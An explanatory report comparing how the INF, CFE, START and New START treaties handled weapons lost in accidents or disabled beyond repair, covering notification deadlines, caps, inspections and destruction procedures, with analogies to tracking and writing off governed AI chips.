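# How arms control treaties account for lost and wrecked weapons, and whether the same rules could work for broken AI chips

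## How treaties count weapons, and why accidents are a problem

Arms control treaties that limit numbers of weapons depend on a count that all the parties accept. Each party declares what it holds, the others check the declaration, and all of them update the record as weapons leave factories, move between bases and are scrapped. A weapon or piece of equipment that a treaty counts, limits or bans is called a treaty-limited item. It is "accountable" until it stops counting under the treaty, at which point it has "left accountability".

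Most changes to the count are planned, but sometimes a missile burns, an aircraft crashes at sea, or a vehicle rusts beyond repair, and the owner reports that it has one fewer. The other side must then decide whether to take the item off the count. Rejecting a true report punishes the owner for bad luck, while accepting a false one lets the owner keep a working weapon that nobody is looking for. Anyone enforcing a limit on AI chips would face the same decision each time an owner reported that a chip had failed.

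What a state gains by falsely reporting accidental losses depends on the kind of treaty. Suppose a treaty allows 700 deployed missiles, and a state that already has 700 falsely reports that five were destroyed in accidents. It may then build and deploy five more, which gives it 705 missiles and a declared total of 700. Under an outright ban it could not build replacements, but it would keep five missiles when it was supposed to eliminate them all. In both cases, once the other side accepts the report, its inspectors no longer expect to find those five missiles. If the state hid five declared missiles without reporting a loss, the inspectors' count would come up five short.

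### The four treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, together with their launchers and support equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. By May 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. The United States treated twelve former Soviet republics as successors to the treaty, and four of them (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine) took an active part in carrying it out. The treaty had no end date, but a party could leave on six months' notice. It ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew.

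The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) on 31 July 1991. It limited long-range nuclear forces: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took part alongside Russia. Missiles that travel by road or rail were difficult to negotiate because some on the American side feared that Moscow could stockpile hidden ones. START therefore limited each side to 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs and 250 spare, non-deployed mobile missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The treaty expired on 5 December 2009.

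New START replaced it. The United States and Russia signed it on 8 April 2010, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States preferred to seek a "better" agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals, as the Arms Control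 Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited non-nuclear weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed it on 19 November 1990, and it entered into force on 9 November 1992. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), each bloc could have up to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. States above their share had 40 months to reduce their weapons to that level.

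CFE still exists in law, but it no longer constrains the armies it was written for. Russia stopped applying it in December 2007 and left on 7 November 2023. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, kept by the government that holds the treaty's official papers, records that all 22 NATO parties then suspended it. Georgia, Moldova and Belarus did the same, and Kazakhstan followed in December 2025. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine are the only parties with no suspension on file.

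### How the parties kept the count

Each treaty began with a shared database. For INF, the two governments exchanged lists of everything they held on 1 November 1987, by site, with map coordinates. The American list has 101 cruise missiles and 29 launchers at Greenham Common in England. The Soviet list has nine SS-20 missiles and nine launchers at Postavy, in today's Belarus. START's database had more technical detail. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* describes a record of numbers, types and locations, along with the characteristics of each missile system.

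Such a list goes out of date within days, so the parties agreed on regular updates and, between updates, notifications, which are formal messages with a set format and deadline. INF parties updated the whole database every six months. They had 48 hours to report that they had eliminated an item. They also had 48 hours after a missile finished a journey to report its route, including its location at least once every four days along the way. No journey could last more than 25 days. Outside such journeys, a missile had to be at a listed location, so a single missile seen anywhere else was a violation, regardless of the totals.

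A count alone cannot show which missile is which. A state could move a missile ahead of the inspectors so that they count it twice, or bring a "lost" one back in place of another. To prevent this, START recorded the serial numbers of mobile ICBMs, which the treaty called unique identifiers. New START extended the practice to all the ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers it covered, and gave inspectors the right to read the numbers on site. A missile written off as lost cannot reappear under its recorded number without risk of detection, so a state that faked the loss would have to keep the missile hidden or forge a new identifier for it.

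Inspectors did the checking on the ground. INF began with a round of visits to confirm the opening figures. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Each side could also permanently monitor the gates of one factory, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. New START dropped the factory monitoring and allowed 18 inspections a year. CFE let its parties visit declared sites and, within a quota, request challenge inspections elsewhere.

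The last part of the system was national technical means, the treaties' term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. INF forbade each party to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. For up to three years, it also let one side ask the other to open the shed roofs at certain bases for long-range mobile missiles. The host had six hours to open the roofs and move the missiles outside, where they stayed until twelve hours after the request.

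These verification methods are better at confirming that a weapon is present than that it is gone. Inspectors at a base can confirm that the 40 missiles on the list are there, but they cannot rule out that a forty-first, reported burned last spring, is hidden 300 kilometres away. Satellite images may show scorch marks from a fire, but they cannot show the serial number of what burned.

### An item counts until its owner shows that it is gone

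The treaties dealt with this weakness by putting the burden on the owner. Under INF's Article X, a missile counted as eliminated only after the owner had both completed the agreed destruction procedures and sent the notification. New START worked in much the same way, and it also defined when counting began. A new mobile missile counted from the time it first left the factory, and a bomber from the time its airframe left its assembly building, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. If the owner reported nothing after that, the treaty treated the item as still existing.

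INF's rule on launch canisters is the clearest statement of the principle. A canister is the closed tube in which some missiles travel and from which they launch, and nobody can tell from outside whether it is full or empty. Under Article VII(10), a canister of the type used for an intermediate-range ballistic missile counted as a complete missile unless the owner "proves to the satisfaction of the other Party" that it contained no such missile. Under the same paragraph, the longest stage of a missile stored in pieces counted as one missile, and so did the bare airframe of a cruise missile. The only general way to remove an item from the count was to eliminate it under the agreed procedures.

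The wording requires the owner to provide the proof and lets the other party judge it, rather than a neutral body or the owner's own engineers. This gives the other party something close to a veto. That was tolerable in a treaty that aimed to eliminate all the weapons it covered, where both sides were about to destroy the canisters anyway.

Later negotiators kept the presumption but narrowed the veto. In the State Department's text of START, a canister is counted as holding a missile from the time it first leaves the plant that loaded it until a missile has been launched from it or removed from it for elimination. Canisters that contain training models or are on static display are exempt. New START repeated the formula almost unchanged. A rule based on defined events is easier to apply, and harder to abuse, than one that depends on satisfying another government. But read alone, this rule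 would permanently count a canister that burned with its missile, because a fire is neither a launch nor a removal for elimination.

A wreck that still counts is a problem for an honest owner, particularly under a ceiling, where it takes up a place that a working missile could fill. START therefore has separate provisions for accidents. *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis (part 2)* lists a section on accidental loss and disablement beyond repair, apart from the sections on planned elimination.

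### Four cases

An item can drop out of service in four ways, and they leave the other side with very different things to examine.

A weapon may be lost without remains, like an aircraft that goes down in deep water. The treaty term is accidental loss, and the other side has little evidence beyond the owner's account and whatever its own sensors picked up. A weapon may also be wrecked but leave remains to examine, like a missile damaged by fire in its shelter. If nobody can repair it, or if repair would not be worth the cost, the term is disablement beyond repair. A weapon that is faulty but repairable should stay on the count. Under New START, a bomber at a repair facility no longer counted toward the limit of 700 deployed systems, but it still counted toward the limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed systems together. When a crew took a missile out of its launcher for maintenance, the owner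 had five days to report the change, and the missile stayed in the database as non-deployed. The owner may also retire a weapon on purpose and eliminate it by the agreed procedure, often with inspectors watching.

False claims are likely at the boundaries between these cases. The owner usually judges whether a weapon is "beyond repair", based on cost and skill. An owner can call a damaged missile a wreck and repair it later, or say that a wreck sank to avoid showing it. Both claims leave the other side with less to check, so rules that require little proof of a loss at sea also weaken the rules for wrecks on land.

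AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, raise the same four cases. A governed chip is one whose location, owner or use is tracked or limited under a law or an agreement. Such a chip may be lost with a cargo ship, burn out while still in its owner's hands, develop a repairable fault, or be scrapped because newer chips do the work more cheaply. A chip registry records governed chips by identifier, owner and location, much like a treaty database, and a write-off is the removal of a chip from the registry because it is lost or destroyed. The owner of a repairable chip can claim it is beyond repair, just as the owner of a damaged missile can. But a long-range missile belongs to a government and needs a special vehicle to move it, whereas a chip usually belongs to a company, fits in a coat pocket, and would be one of a great many entries in its registry.

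## Reporting a lost or wrecked item: the rules in four treaties

Under all four treaties, an owner who lost a weapon in an accident had to notify the other side. The treaties differed in what they then required, which could be access to the site, a written investigation, the destruction of whatever remained, or nothing further. The accident clauses are only a few sentences long and are in the treaties' protocols, annexes with the same legal force as the main text.

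### INF: notice within 48 hours and a visit to the site

The INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) covers accidents in its last section, "Other Types of Elimination". If an item was lost or destroyed in an accident, its owner had 48 hours to report it as eliminated. The notification had to give the item's type, its approximate or assumed location, and the circumstances. The other side then had the right to inspect "the specific point at which the accident occurred", so that it could be confident the item was gone.

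The rule covered missiles, launchers, launch canisters and Soviet missile transporter vehicles, so even a burnt-out truck could require a notification. The owner had to give the type of item but not its serial number.

An accident needed less confirmation than a planned elimination. Just before a planned elimination, an inspector confirmed the type and number of items, and afterward representatives of both sides signed a record. After an accident, the other side did not have to sign anything. The accident clause also set no deadline for the site visit and did not require the owner to leave the wreckage in place. If a missile had fallen into the sea, the owner could report an assumed location, so inspectors might have no specific point to visit. The inspection right was therefore most useful for wreckage on land.

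The INF Treaty set no limit on accidental losses, although the same section capped static displays at 15 missiles, 15 launch canisters and 15 launchers per side. The treaty also had no clause for a damaged missile that the owner still held. Presumably the owner had to eliminate such a missile by the ordinary procedure, which the parties could agree to vary as long as the result was the same. The lack of a clause mattered little, because the owner had to destroy every missile anyway.

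### CFE: documents within 90 days and a limit on credit

CFE's accident clause, Section IX of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990), only let a state subtract a limited number of weapons destroyed in accidents from its reduction liability. This liability was the number of weapons the state had to destroy or otherwise reduce to reach its ceiling, or "maximum level for holdings", in each of the five categories of weapon. Each state notified the others of its ceilings when it signed the treaty.

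To get the credit, the owner had to notify every other party within seven days of the accident, giving the type of item, the date, the approximate location and the circumstances. Within 90 days of the notification, the owner also had to send them documentary evidence, "such as a report of the investigation". If anything about the accident was ambiguous, the reduction was not complete "until final resolution of the matter".

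A state received the credit only if it met the seven-day deadline. On a literal reading, a state that reported a crash on the eighth day had to destroy another aircraft in its place. The ambiguity clause does not define an ambiguity, set a deadline for resolving one or specify who decides, so a party with a plausible doubt could probably delay the credit for a long time. This resembles INF's treatment of launch canisters, where the owner had to satisfy the other side.

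The owner's documents did not have to include photographs of the destroyed item, according to the American commentary on these rules, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*. Many aircraft are lost at sea, where nobody can photograph the wreck, and the drafters wanted states to receive credit for those "splashes". Section IX also gave the other parties no right to visit the accident site, so they had to judge the claim from the owner's investigation and whatever they knew from other sources.

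According to the same analysis, all the parties were open to giving credit for weapons destroyed in normal operations and training. They applied Section IX provisionally from signature, almost two years before the treaty entered into force. It was the only provision that gave credit for reductions during that time, so a state that cut up surplus tanks early got no credit for them.

#### What the 1.5 percent cap allowed

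The credit in each category could not exceed 1.5 percent of the state's notified ceiling. Because this limit was based on the ceiling rather than actual holdings, a state with a large surplus of old weapons did not get a larger allowance.

A separate rule in the protocol, which let states convert some tanks into civilian vehicles such as bulldozers and fire engines, may indicate the figure for the largest army. For a large army, the limit was 5.7 percent of its tank ceiling, up to a maximum of 750 tanks. The two limits are equal at a ceiling of about 13,160 tanks (750 divided by 0.057). This was probably close to the Soviet ceiling, since the Soviet Union was the main supporter of conversion, but that is an inference from the arithmetic.

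A state with that ceiling had an accident allowance of 197 tanks. If it started with 20,000 tanks, its reduction liability would be 6,840, and with the full accident credit it would have to reduce 6,643 tanks by other means. If accidents destroyed 250 tanks during the period, the last 53 would earn no credit. The state would still have to reduce 6,643 others, leaving it with 13,107 tanks, 53 below its ceiling.

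The cap also limited what a state could gain by lying. If all 197 claims were false, the state would have 197 hidden tanks on top of its 13,160. The other parties could calculate that figure in advance, without examining any wrecks. For a whole bloc, if its members' ceilings added up to the bloc limits, the largest possible credit was about 300 tanks, 450 armoured combat vehicles, 300 artillery pieces, 102 combat aircraft and 30 attack helicopters. A loss allowance for AI chips could set a similar limit, although the right percentage would depend on how often chips actually disappear.

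The cap no longer mattered once a state had met its liability. The American analysis describes the credit as covering losses during the 40-month reduction period, and the reduction protocol has no separate procedure for later accidents. If a tank burned in 1998, its owner would presumably just have reported lower holdings in the regular exchange of information, and could then have replaced the tank without exceeding its ceiling. If so, the rules on accidents were stricter during the reduction period than afterwards, when a false loss claim would have made room for a new tank.

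#### Aircraft shot down as target drones

CFE had a similar rule for a kind of deliberate destruction that inspectors could not easily watch. A state could turn surplus combat aircraft into target drones and shoot them down, but no more than 200 during the reduction period. Its own forces had to destroy the drone in flight. If they missed and a self-destruct mechanism destroyed it instead, the aircraft still counted as a target drone.

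The owner had to notify all the other parties of the aircraft's type and where it was destroyed, then send documentary evidence within 90 days. Ambiguities delayed the reduction, as they did for accidents. If the forces missed and the drone came down some other way, the owner could recover it or, depending on the circumstances, claim an accident under Section IX. Such a claim counted against the 1.5 percent allowance.

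The American analysis explains this rule more fully than the accident rule. Negotiators could not agree on an explicit right to inspect the destruction of target drones, so they limited the number of drones and required evidence instead. The accident cap may have had the same origin, since accidents and target drones were the only two forms of destruction that could take place away from a designated reduction site. But CFE also capped conversion and static display, where inspectors did have access, so a lack of inspection cannot be the only reason for its caps. The drone allowance was also much larger, at 200 aircraft for a single state compared with about 102 aircraft accidents for a whole bloc.

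### START: notice for a loss, elimination for a wreck

START set separate rules for the two cases that INF and CFE had treated together. If an item was lost in an accident "in the judgment of the Party possessing" it, the owner sent a notification, and the item stopped counting from the actual or assumed date of the loss. Under the procedure described in *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, the other side did not have to agree and had no special right to visit the site.

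The owner also judged whether an item was disabled beyond repair. After giving notice, the owner still had to eliminate the item, either where it lay or at a conversion or elimination facility, following the ordinary procedures "including inspection". The item remained in the count until those procedures were complete.

The meaning of "including inspection" depended on the type of item. Inspectors had to watch the elimination of a mobile ICBM. They had a right to inspect a heavy bomber, usually after its elimination was complete. They had no right to inspect the elimination of a missile silo, because satellites could observe it. A disabled item therefore got as much scrutiny as a working one of the same type that the owner had decided to scrap.

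START's accident rules also covered silos, mobile launchers, submarine launch tubes, heavy bombers and launch canisters, so an owner could report a canister that burned with its missile as an accidental loss. The only missiles the rules listed were mobile ICBMs, because START did not limit the number of other missiles held outside launchers.

The owner had five days to report either kind of accident. The *Protocol on Notifications Relating to the Treaty* (1991) required the report to give the number and type of items, their location and the date. For a mobile ICBM, the owner also had to give the data from its unique identifier. A report of a loss had to include the approximate or assumed location, the assumed date and, if known, the circumstances. A report of disablement always had to describe the circumstances, presumably because the owner still had the item and could find out what had happened.

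An accident needed only one notification, even if it affected several categories of item, such as a missile, its canister and its launcher. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* says that notifications were meant to help the other side understand what its satellites detected and prepare for inspections. Analysts could compare the reported date and place with their satellite images. If the report described a fire, for example, they might find signs of it, or see the base operating normally that day.

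The two procedures gave a dishonest state a reason to report a wreck as "lost" rather than "disabled". The owner had to destroy a disabled item under whatever inspection applied to it, but had to send only the notification for a lost one.

#### Why the public could not read the reports

START also kept accident reports secret. On 4 May 1994, the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which handled questions of implementation, agreed the rules for publishing notifications. The US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) records that the parties agreed not to release the contents of notifications about accidental loss or disablement beyond repair, and set no date for releasing them later. Officials who needed the information to carry out the treaty could still see it.

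After three months, the parties could usually release a notification of a completed planned elimination, and they could also release the six-monthly updates to the database. An outside researcher might therefore see that a total had fallen by one without being able to read the official explanation.

The annex gives no reason for treating accidents differently. Governments may have wanted to avoid embarrassment or hide weaknesses in their forces. The other government could still check a claim, but journalists and independent analysts could not compare the official report with what they knew. The secrecy also makes it harder to judge how the rules worked in practice, because the public record of accidents has to come largely from other sources.

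### New START: a wreck counts as eliminated

New START again covered lost and wrecked weapons with one rule. Under Part Three, Section VI of its protocol, a weapon that was lost in an accident or disabled beyond repair already met the treaty's requirement for elimination, so the owner did not have to cut up the wreck, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. The analysis mentions no special inspection, documentary evidence or cap.

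The same analysis says that disablement beyond repair "includes considerable financial costs that make recovery or repair impractical". An owner could therefore write off a bomber that would cost too much to repair, or a missile on the seabed that would cost too much to raise, even if the work were technically possible. The analysis does not say how high the cost must be or who decides. In practice the owner would make the first judgment, because only the owner would have examined the damage and priced the repair.

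Repair cost is a poor test of whether an item is gone. The result can change if parts get cheaper or the owner's budget grows, and a state that wants an extra weapon may be willing to pay far more than a repair is normally worth. The test is sensible for an honest owner, since an air force may reasonably refuse to spend half the price of a new bomber on rebuilding an old one.

New START kept START's five-day deadline. The notification had to include the number and type of items, their location with geographic coordinates, the date of the change and, where applicable, the unique identifier. START had also required the circumstances of an accident, but the analysis does not list them among New START's required contents. The other side would, however, know exactly which weapon the owner had written off from its identifier.

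Suppose a fire on 1 March ruins a road-mobile ICBM but leaves its casing in the shelter. Under both START and New START, the owner must report the damage by 6 March. The missile still counts under START until the owner has destroyed the remains in front of inspectors, but under New START it stops counting after the report, even though the casing is still in the shelter.

### The four treaties compared

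| | INF | CFE | START: accidental loss | START: disablement beyond repair | New START: either case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who judges** | Owner reports; other side may check the site | Owner claims; ambiguities must be resolved | Owner | Owner | Owner, by implication |
| **Deadline for notice** | 48 hours | 7 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| **Contents of notice** | Type, approximate or assumed location, circumstances | Type, date, approximate location, circumstances | Number and type, approximate or assumed location, assumed date, circumstances if known; identifier for mobile ICBMs | Number and type, location, date, circumstances; identifier for mobile ICBMs | Number and type, location, date; identifier where applicable |
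| **Evidence owed** | None beyond the notice | Documents within 90 days of the notice | None beyond the notice | The item itself, for elimination | None beyond the notice |
| **Inspection right under the clause** | Exact point of the accident | None | None | Same as for planned elimination of that type | None mentioned |
| **Cap** | None | 1.5 percent of the ceiling in each category | None | None | None mentioned |
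| **When the item leaves the count** | On notification, by implication | On timely notice, unless ambiguities remain | Stated or assumed date of the loss | Through the elimination procedure | On loss or disablement, once notified |

### Why the rules differ

The official explanations come only from the American government, which wrote the article-by-article analyses. The one for New START went to the Senate with the treaty in May 2010, as part of the US Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). The analyses explain some choices well but don't explain others, so several of the reasons below are inferences.

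Three of the treaties seem to have applied their routine reporting deadlines to accidents. INF gave owners 48 hours to report any elimination, planned or accidental. START and New START gave them five days to report most database changes. There is no sign that negotiators worked out how long an accident investigation takes. Five days is probably too short for a full account of a crash at sea, which may be why START required the circumstances only if the owner knew them. CFE handled this better by separating the first notice from the evidence.

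In July 2009 the American and Russian presidents told their New START negotiators to adapt START's verification system, simplify it and make it cheaper. The Congressional Research Service describes the resulting conversion and elimination rules as "far less demanding" than START's and says they gave both countries more flexibility in how they reduced their forces. Neither source explains the accident clause in particular, but its simpler rule fits the presidents' aim. Destroying a wreck under inspection costs money, and accidents involving long-range missiles and bombers are rare enough that negotiators may have thought the saving worth the risk.

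The START analysis also shows what New START gave up. Under START, a heavy bomber being scrapped stopped counting when its owner cut off the tail, and the owner then had 60 days to finish scrapping it. The analysis says the deadline was meant to prevent a build-up of items that "are not accountable but have not met elimination requirements". A disabled bomber under New START is close to that description, because it no longer counts even though nobody has had to cut it apart. Satellites may be able to see it on an airfield, but the accident clause, as the analysis describes it, does not require the owner to leave it there.

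INF's right to inspect the accident site is harder to explain. It was possibly included because INF was a total ban, so even one false claim would break the treaty's central promise. New START, by contrast, allowed 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so one extra missile was about 0.14 percent of the permitted force.

But a ban also makes a hidden missile easier to recognise. Once all the legal ones are gone, any sighting proves a violation, while under a ceiling a hidden missile looks like hundreds of permitted ones. By that reasoning, site visits were more necessary under START than under INF. Secrecy may explain the difference better. INF's missiles were about to leave service, so their owners had less to hide. An accident under START could happen at a working base, with weapons the owner meant to keep for decades.

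CFE probably relied on documents because it covered so many parties and weapons. Giving each of its more than twenty parties a right to visit every accident would have been difficult to organise, whereas an investigation report could go to all of them at once. The number of parties cannot be the whole explanation, because CFE let them inspect planned reductions without a quota or a right of refusal. But those reductions took place at designated sites, while a training accident could happen anywhere in Europe.

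The size and number of the weapons probably mattered for the cap as well. Tanks and combat aircraft are small compared with missile silos and submarines, each bloc could have thousands of them, and armies lose some every year in training. The other parties could not closely examine so many plausible accidents, but they could limit the total. A few missile accidents over the life of a treaty would be easier to examine individually, which may be why neither INF nor START set a cap. That reasoning does not justify START's rule for accidental loss, which let the owner take missiles off the count with no cap and no need for documentary evidence or a site visit.

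## Destroying a disabled item so that the other side can confirm it

Under START, the road-mobile ICBM that burned on 1 March in the earlier example still counts after its owner reports the damage. The owner must then destroy the remaining casing in a way the other side can confirm.

### One missile, from first notice to removal from the count

The owner first sent another notification, 30 days before the destruction. According to the American legal analysis *START I*, this notice gave the number of missiles and canisters, the date and the place, so that the other side could prepare a team. If the owner sent it on 6 March along with the damage report, destruction could begin on 5 April. The owner could destroy a disabled missile where it lay, but had to take a working one to a listed elimination facility.

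The visiting team could have up to 20 inspectors, twice the limit for START's routine inspections. Under the treaty's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* (1991), the team had to announce its arrival at least 72 hours ahead, and the host then gave it a schedule of the work. If the work was delayed by more than five days after the team had arrived, the inspectors had to leave the country unless both sides agreed otherwise.

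The owner could remove much of the missile before the inspectors saw it. The owner had to take off the re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. START's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1991) also let the owner remove the guidance electronics and decoys, take the missile out of its canister, separate the stages and remove the propellant, though not in a way that preserved it for reuse. The owner could remove the re-entry vehicles months earlier at a maintenance site, and the treaty put no further limits on what the owner did with them or the warheads inside.

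The inspectors then measured the missile, confirmed the type and number of items, and read the unique identifier together with the host's staff, all before any cutting or burning. That order matters whenever destruction would also destroy the serial number, as shredding a chip might. If the inspectors could not tell what was inside a closed canister, the host had to resolve the problem by letting them look through a maintenance hatch or a specially cut hole, or by taking the missile out. Soviet negotiators resisted a rule that would always require removal. They argued that the solid fuel was unstable outside its climate-controlled canister and insisted as a matter of principle that the canister was part of the missile.

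Identifying a burnt missile is probably the hardest step, because heat can warp the casing and ruin the label. START's procedures were written for items that inspectors could recognise. If the procedures did not fit an item, the owner could not eliminate it until the treaty's commission had agreed on a new one. This was the case for the B-2 bomber, which has no tail section to cut off. A badly distorted wreck might also have needed a new procedure.

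The owner then had to burn or blow up any stage that still held fuel. After that, it had to destroy the motor cases, the nozzles, the skirts that join the stages, the front section and the mechanism that releases the warheads, either by crushing, flattening or blowing them up or by cutting them into two roughly equal pieces. A separate rule covered the canister. For example, the owner could crush a one-piece canister, cut it in half, or cut it into three with end pieces at least 1.5 metres long. In the example, the fire has already consumed the fuel, but the owner must still crush or cut the empty casing.

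Inspectors had to watch all of this. For burning and explosions, the host gave them binoculars and chose where they stood. If a new team took over during a long series of eliminations, the departing leader first had to watch until the last item was eliminated and sign for the number completed. The host could not resume work until the new inspectors had finished their briefing, so no missile was destroyed unobserved during the handover.

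The team leader and one of the host's escorts then completed a factual report of the inspectors' measurements and observations. Governments, not the inspectors, judged compliance after analysts in their capitals had studied the report. An inspector who had watched one missile burn could not know whether its owner was complying with the rest of the treaty.

The missile left the count once the procedures were complete, and the owner then sent the usual notification to update the database. If the work in the example ended on 7 April, the missile stayed in the count for 37 days after the fire.

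Because the owner had to destroy the missile, the inspectors never had to decide whether it had really been beyond repair, which is often the hardest part of a claim for outsiders to check. An owner that exaggerated the damage would have destroyed a repairable missile and gained nothing.

### Choosing what to destroy

The procedures for other weapons differ in detail but share a few principles. One is that the owner must present a whole item. CFE's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* required a tank to arrive at the reduction site with its hull, turret and main gun, including the gun's breech and the mountings it pivots on. For a combat aircraft, the minimum was the fuselage. In each case the parts had to form "a complete assembly". Without this rule, a state could have got credit for a hull and kept the turret and gun for another tank.

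The rule could exclude some wrecks, such as a tank that had lost its turret in an explosion. The owner would presumably have had to claim that tank under the accident clause, which had a 1.5 percent cap.

Factories build aircraft and launchers in sections and then join them, so taking one apart at a joint is only disassembly. INF, START and CFE therefore all required cuts away from the joints. Under START, the owner of a heavy bomber had to sever the tail "at a location obviously not an assembly joint". The word "obviously" probably helped anyone judging the cut from a satellite image. For helicopters, CFE required a cut that left the joint inside the severed tail, so that nobody could simply bolt on a new tail.

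START made an exception for a bomber's wings, which the owner could remove at any location and by any method. But the owner also had to cut the fuselage in two where the wings attach. An undamaged wing was then of little use, because that airframe had nowhere to mount it.

The cuts also had to ruin the parts that are hardest to replace. To destroy a tank by cutting, a CFE state had to do the following:

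- weld the breech shut in at least two places, or cut through the ring around it
- cut the gun barrel within 100 millimetres of that ring
- sever one of the gun's pivots together with its mounting
- cut two large sections out of the rim of the opening where the turret sits
- cut away the parts of the hull that hold the final drives, the gears that turn the tracks.

An army can take a new engine from its stores, but to restore this tank it would have to rebuild the armoured hull and find another gun.

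CFE also allowed a state to destroy a tank with explosives, to squeeze the hull and turret until each was at least 20 percent narrower, or to drop a wrecking ball on it. The ball had to crack the hull in at least three places and the turret in at least one. States could choose a different method for each tank and use any tools, because the protocol mostly specified the damage, which inspectors could check by looking.

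The owner could usually keep everything else. CFE states could keep and reuse any part that the rules did not list for destruction, and according to START's analysis, the same was true of mobile missiles. Under INF, the owner could remove the nuclear device and guidance system before a missile reached the elimination facility. Salvage made destruction cheaper and kept the most secret components away from foreign inspectors.

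INF stopped owners from gaining test data while eliminating missiles. Its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* required an inspector to confirm that a stage carried no data-collecting instruments before the owner burned it. Without that check, the owner could have used each elimination as a motor test.

Salvage poses a risk to the other side, since a guidance system from a destroyed missile can serve as a spare for a hidden one. Allowing it works only if the destroyed parts are the ones that limit how many weapons a state can field. New START took this reasoning furthest. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the owner of a solid-fuel missile had to destroy only the first-stage motor. The owner could blow it up. Alternatively, the owner could burn out the fuel and then cut the case in two or make a hole in it at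 least a metre wide, or wash out the fuel and then crush, flatten or cut the case. This matched the treaty's counting rule, which counted the first stage of a missile stored in pieces as the missile. The owner could apparently keep the upper stages.

### Watching, checking afterwards and looking from above

The treaties combined inspectors and satellites in different ways, and several also required the owner to leave the remains in the open for a fixed period.

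| Item | What inspectors did | How long remains stayed visible |
|---|---|---|
| **INF: missiles** | Watched the destruction | No set period |
| **START: mobile ICBMs** | Watched the destruction | No set period |
| **START: heavy bombers** | Could check the type at the start or the end, depending on the bomber | 90 days, or until an inspection of the result |
| **START: missile silos** | Nothing | 90 days |
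| **New START: solid-fuel missiles with an intact motor case** | Could check the result within 30 days | 60 days, or 30 if part of a batch |
| **New START: missile silos** | Could check the result within 30 days | 60 days |
| **New START: heavy bombers** | Nothing | 60 days |

Continuous observation gives the strongest evidence. Under INF, an inspector watched each missile stage continuously, from the check for instruments until the burning ended. The long plume from a solid-fuel motor is difficult to fake, so the inspector could tell that the casing had held real fuel and was now ruined.

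Keeping inspectors on site is also the most expensive method. Under START, the inspectors at a site could be replaced no more than once every three weeks, so they could be there for a long time. A full team of 20 would spend 7,300 inspector-days a year at a site that operated year-round. The host had to house and escort the inspectors and fit its work around their arrivals.

Even so, observers could miss things. They saw only what happened after they arrived, and by then the owner could have removed the guidance system and other parts. When a missile was burned or blown up, the host chose where they stood. They also could not tell from watching one missile burn whether the owner had another it had never declared.

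New START replaced the requirement to watch an elimination with a right to inspect the result. The owner sent notice 30 days before an elimination, within five days of starting it, and within five days of finishing it. The other side could then visit within the next 30 days. To make these visits worthwhile, the owner had to collect eliminated missiles into two batches a year, each with about a quarter of that year's scheduled eliminations. The same rule applied to mobile launchers.

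Suppose a state planned to eliminate 40 solid-fuel missiles at one facility in a year. It would group them in batches of about ten, and the other side could examine 20 of them in two visits. START limited its short inspections to ten people and normally 24 hours. If New START's visits were similar in size and length, the two visits would take about 20 inspector-days on site, compared with 7,300 for a full team that stayed all year.

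The saving left about half the missiles uninspected. The other side could visit between batches instead, but no more than twice a year at the same facility. The owner also assembled the batches, so they were not a random sample. To fake the elimination of one missile, a state would have kept it out of the batches and hoped that nobody visited between them.

An inspector who arrives afterwards also sees less. New START inspectors could read the identifier on an eliminated missile and match the remains to an entry in the database. But an empty motor case with a hole in it does not show when its fuel burned, or whether it ever held any. A state with a spare case and a forged identifier might pass this check more easily than it could deceive someone who watched the motor burn. According to the analysis, an owner who blew up the first stage then only had to send a notification of completion, presumably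 because little was left to display.

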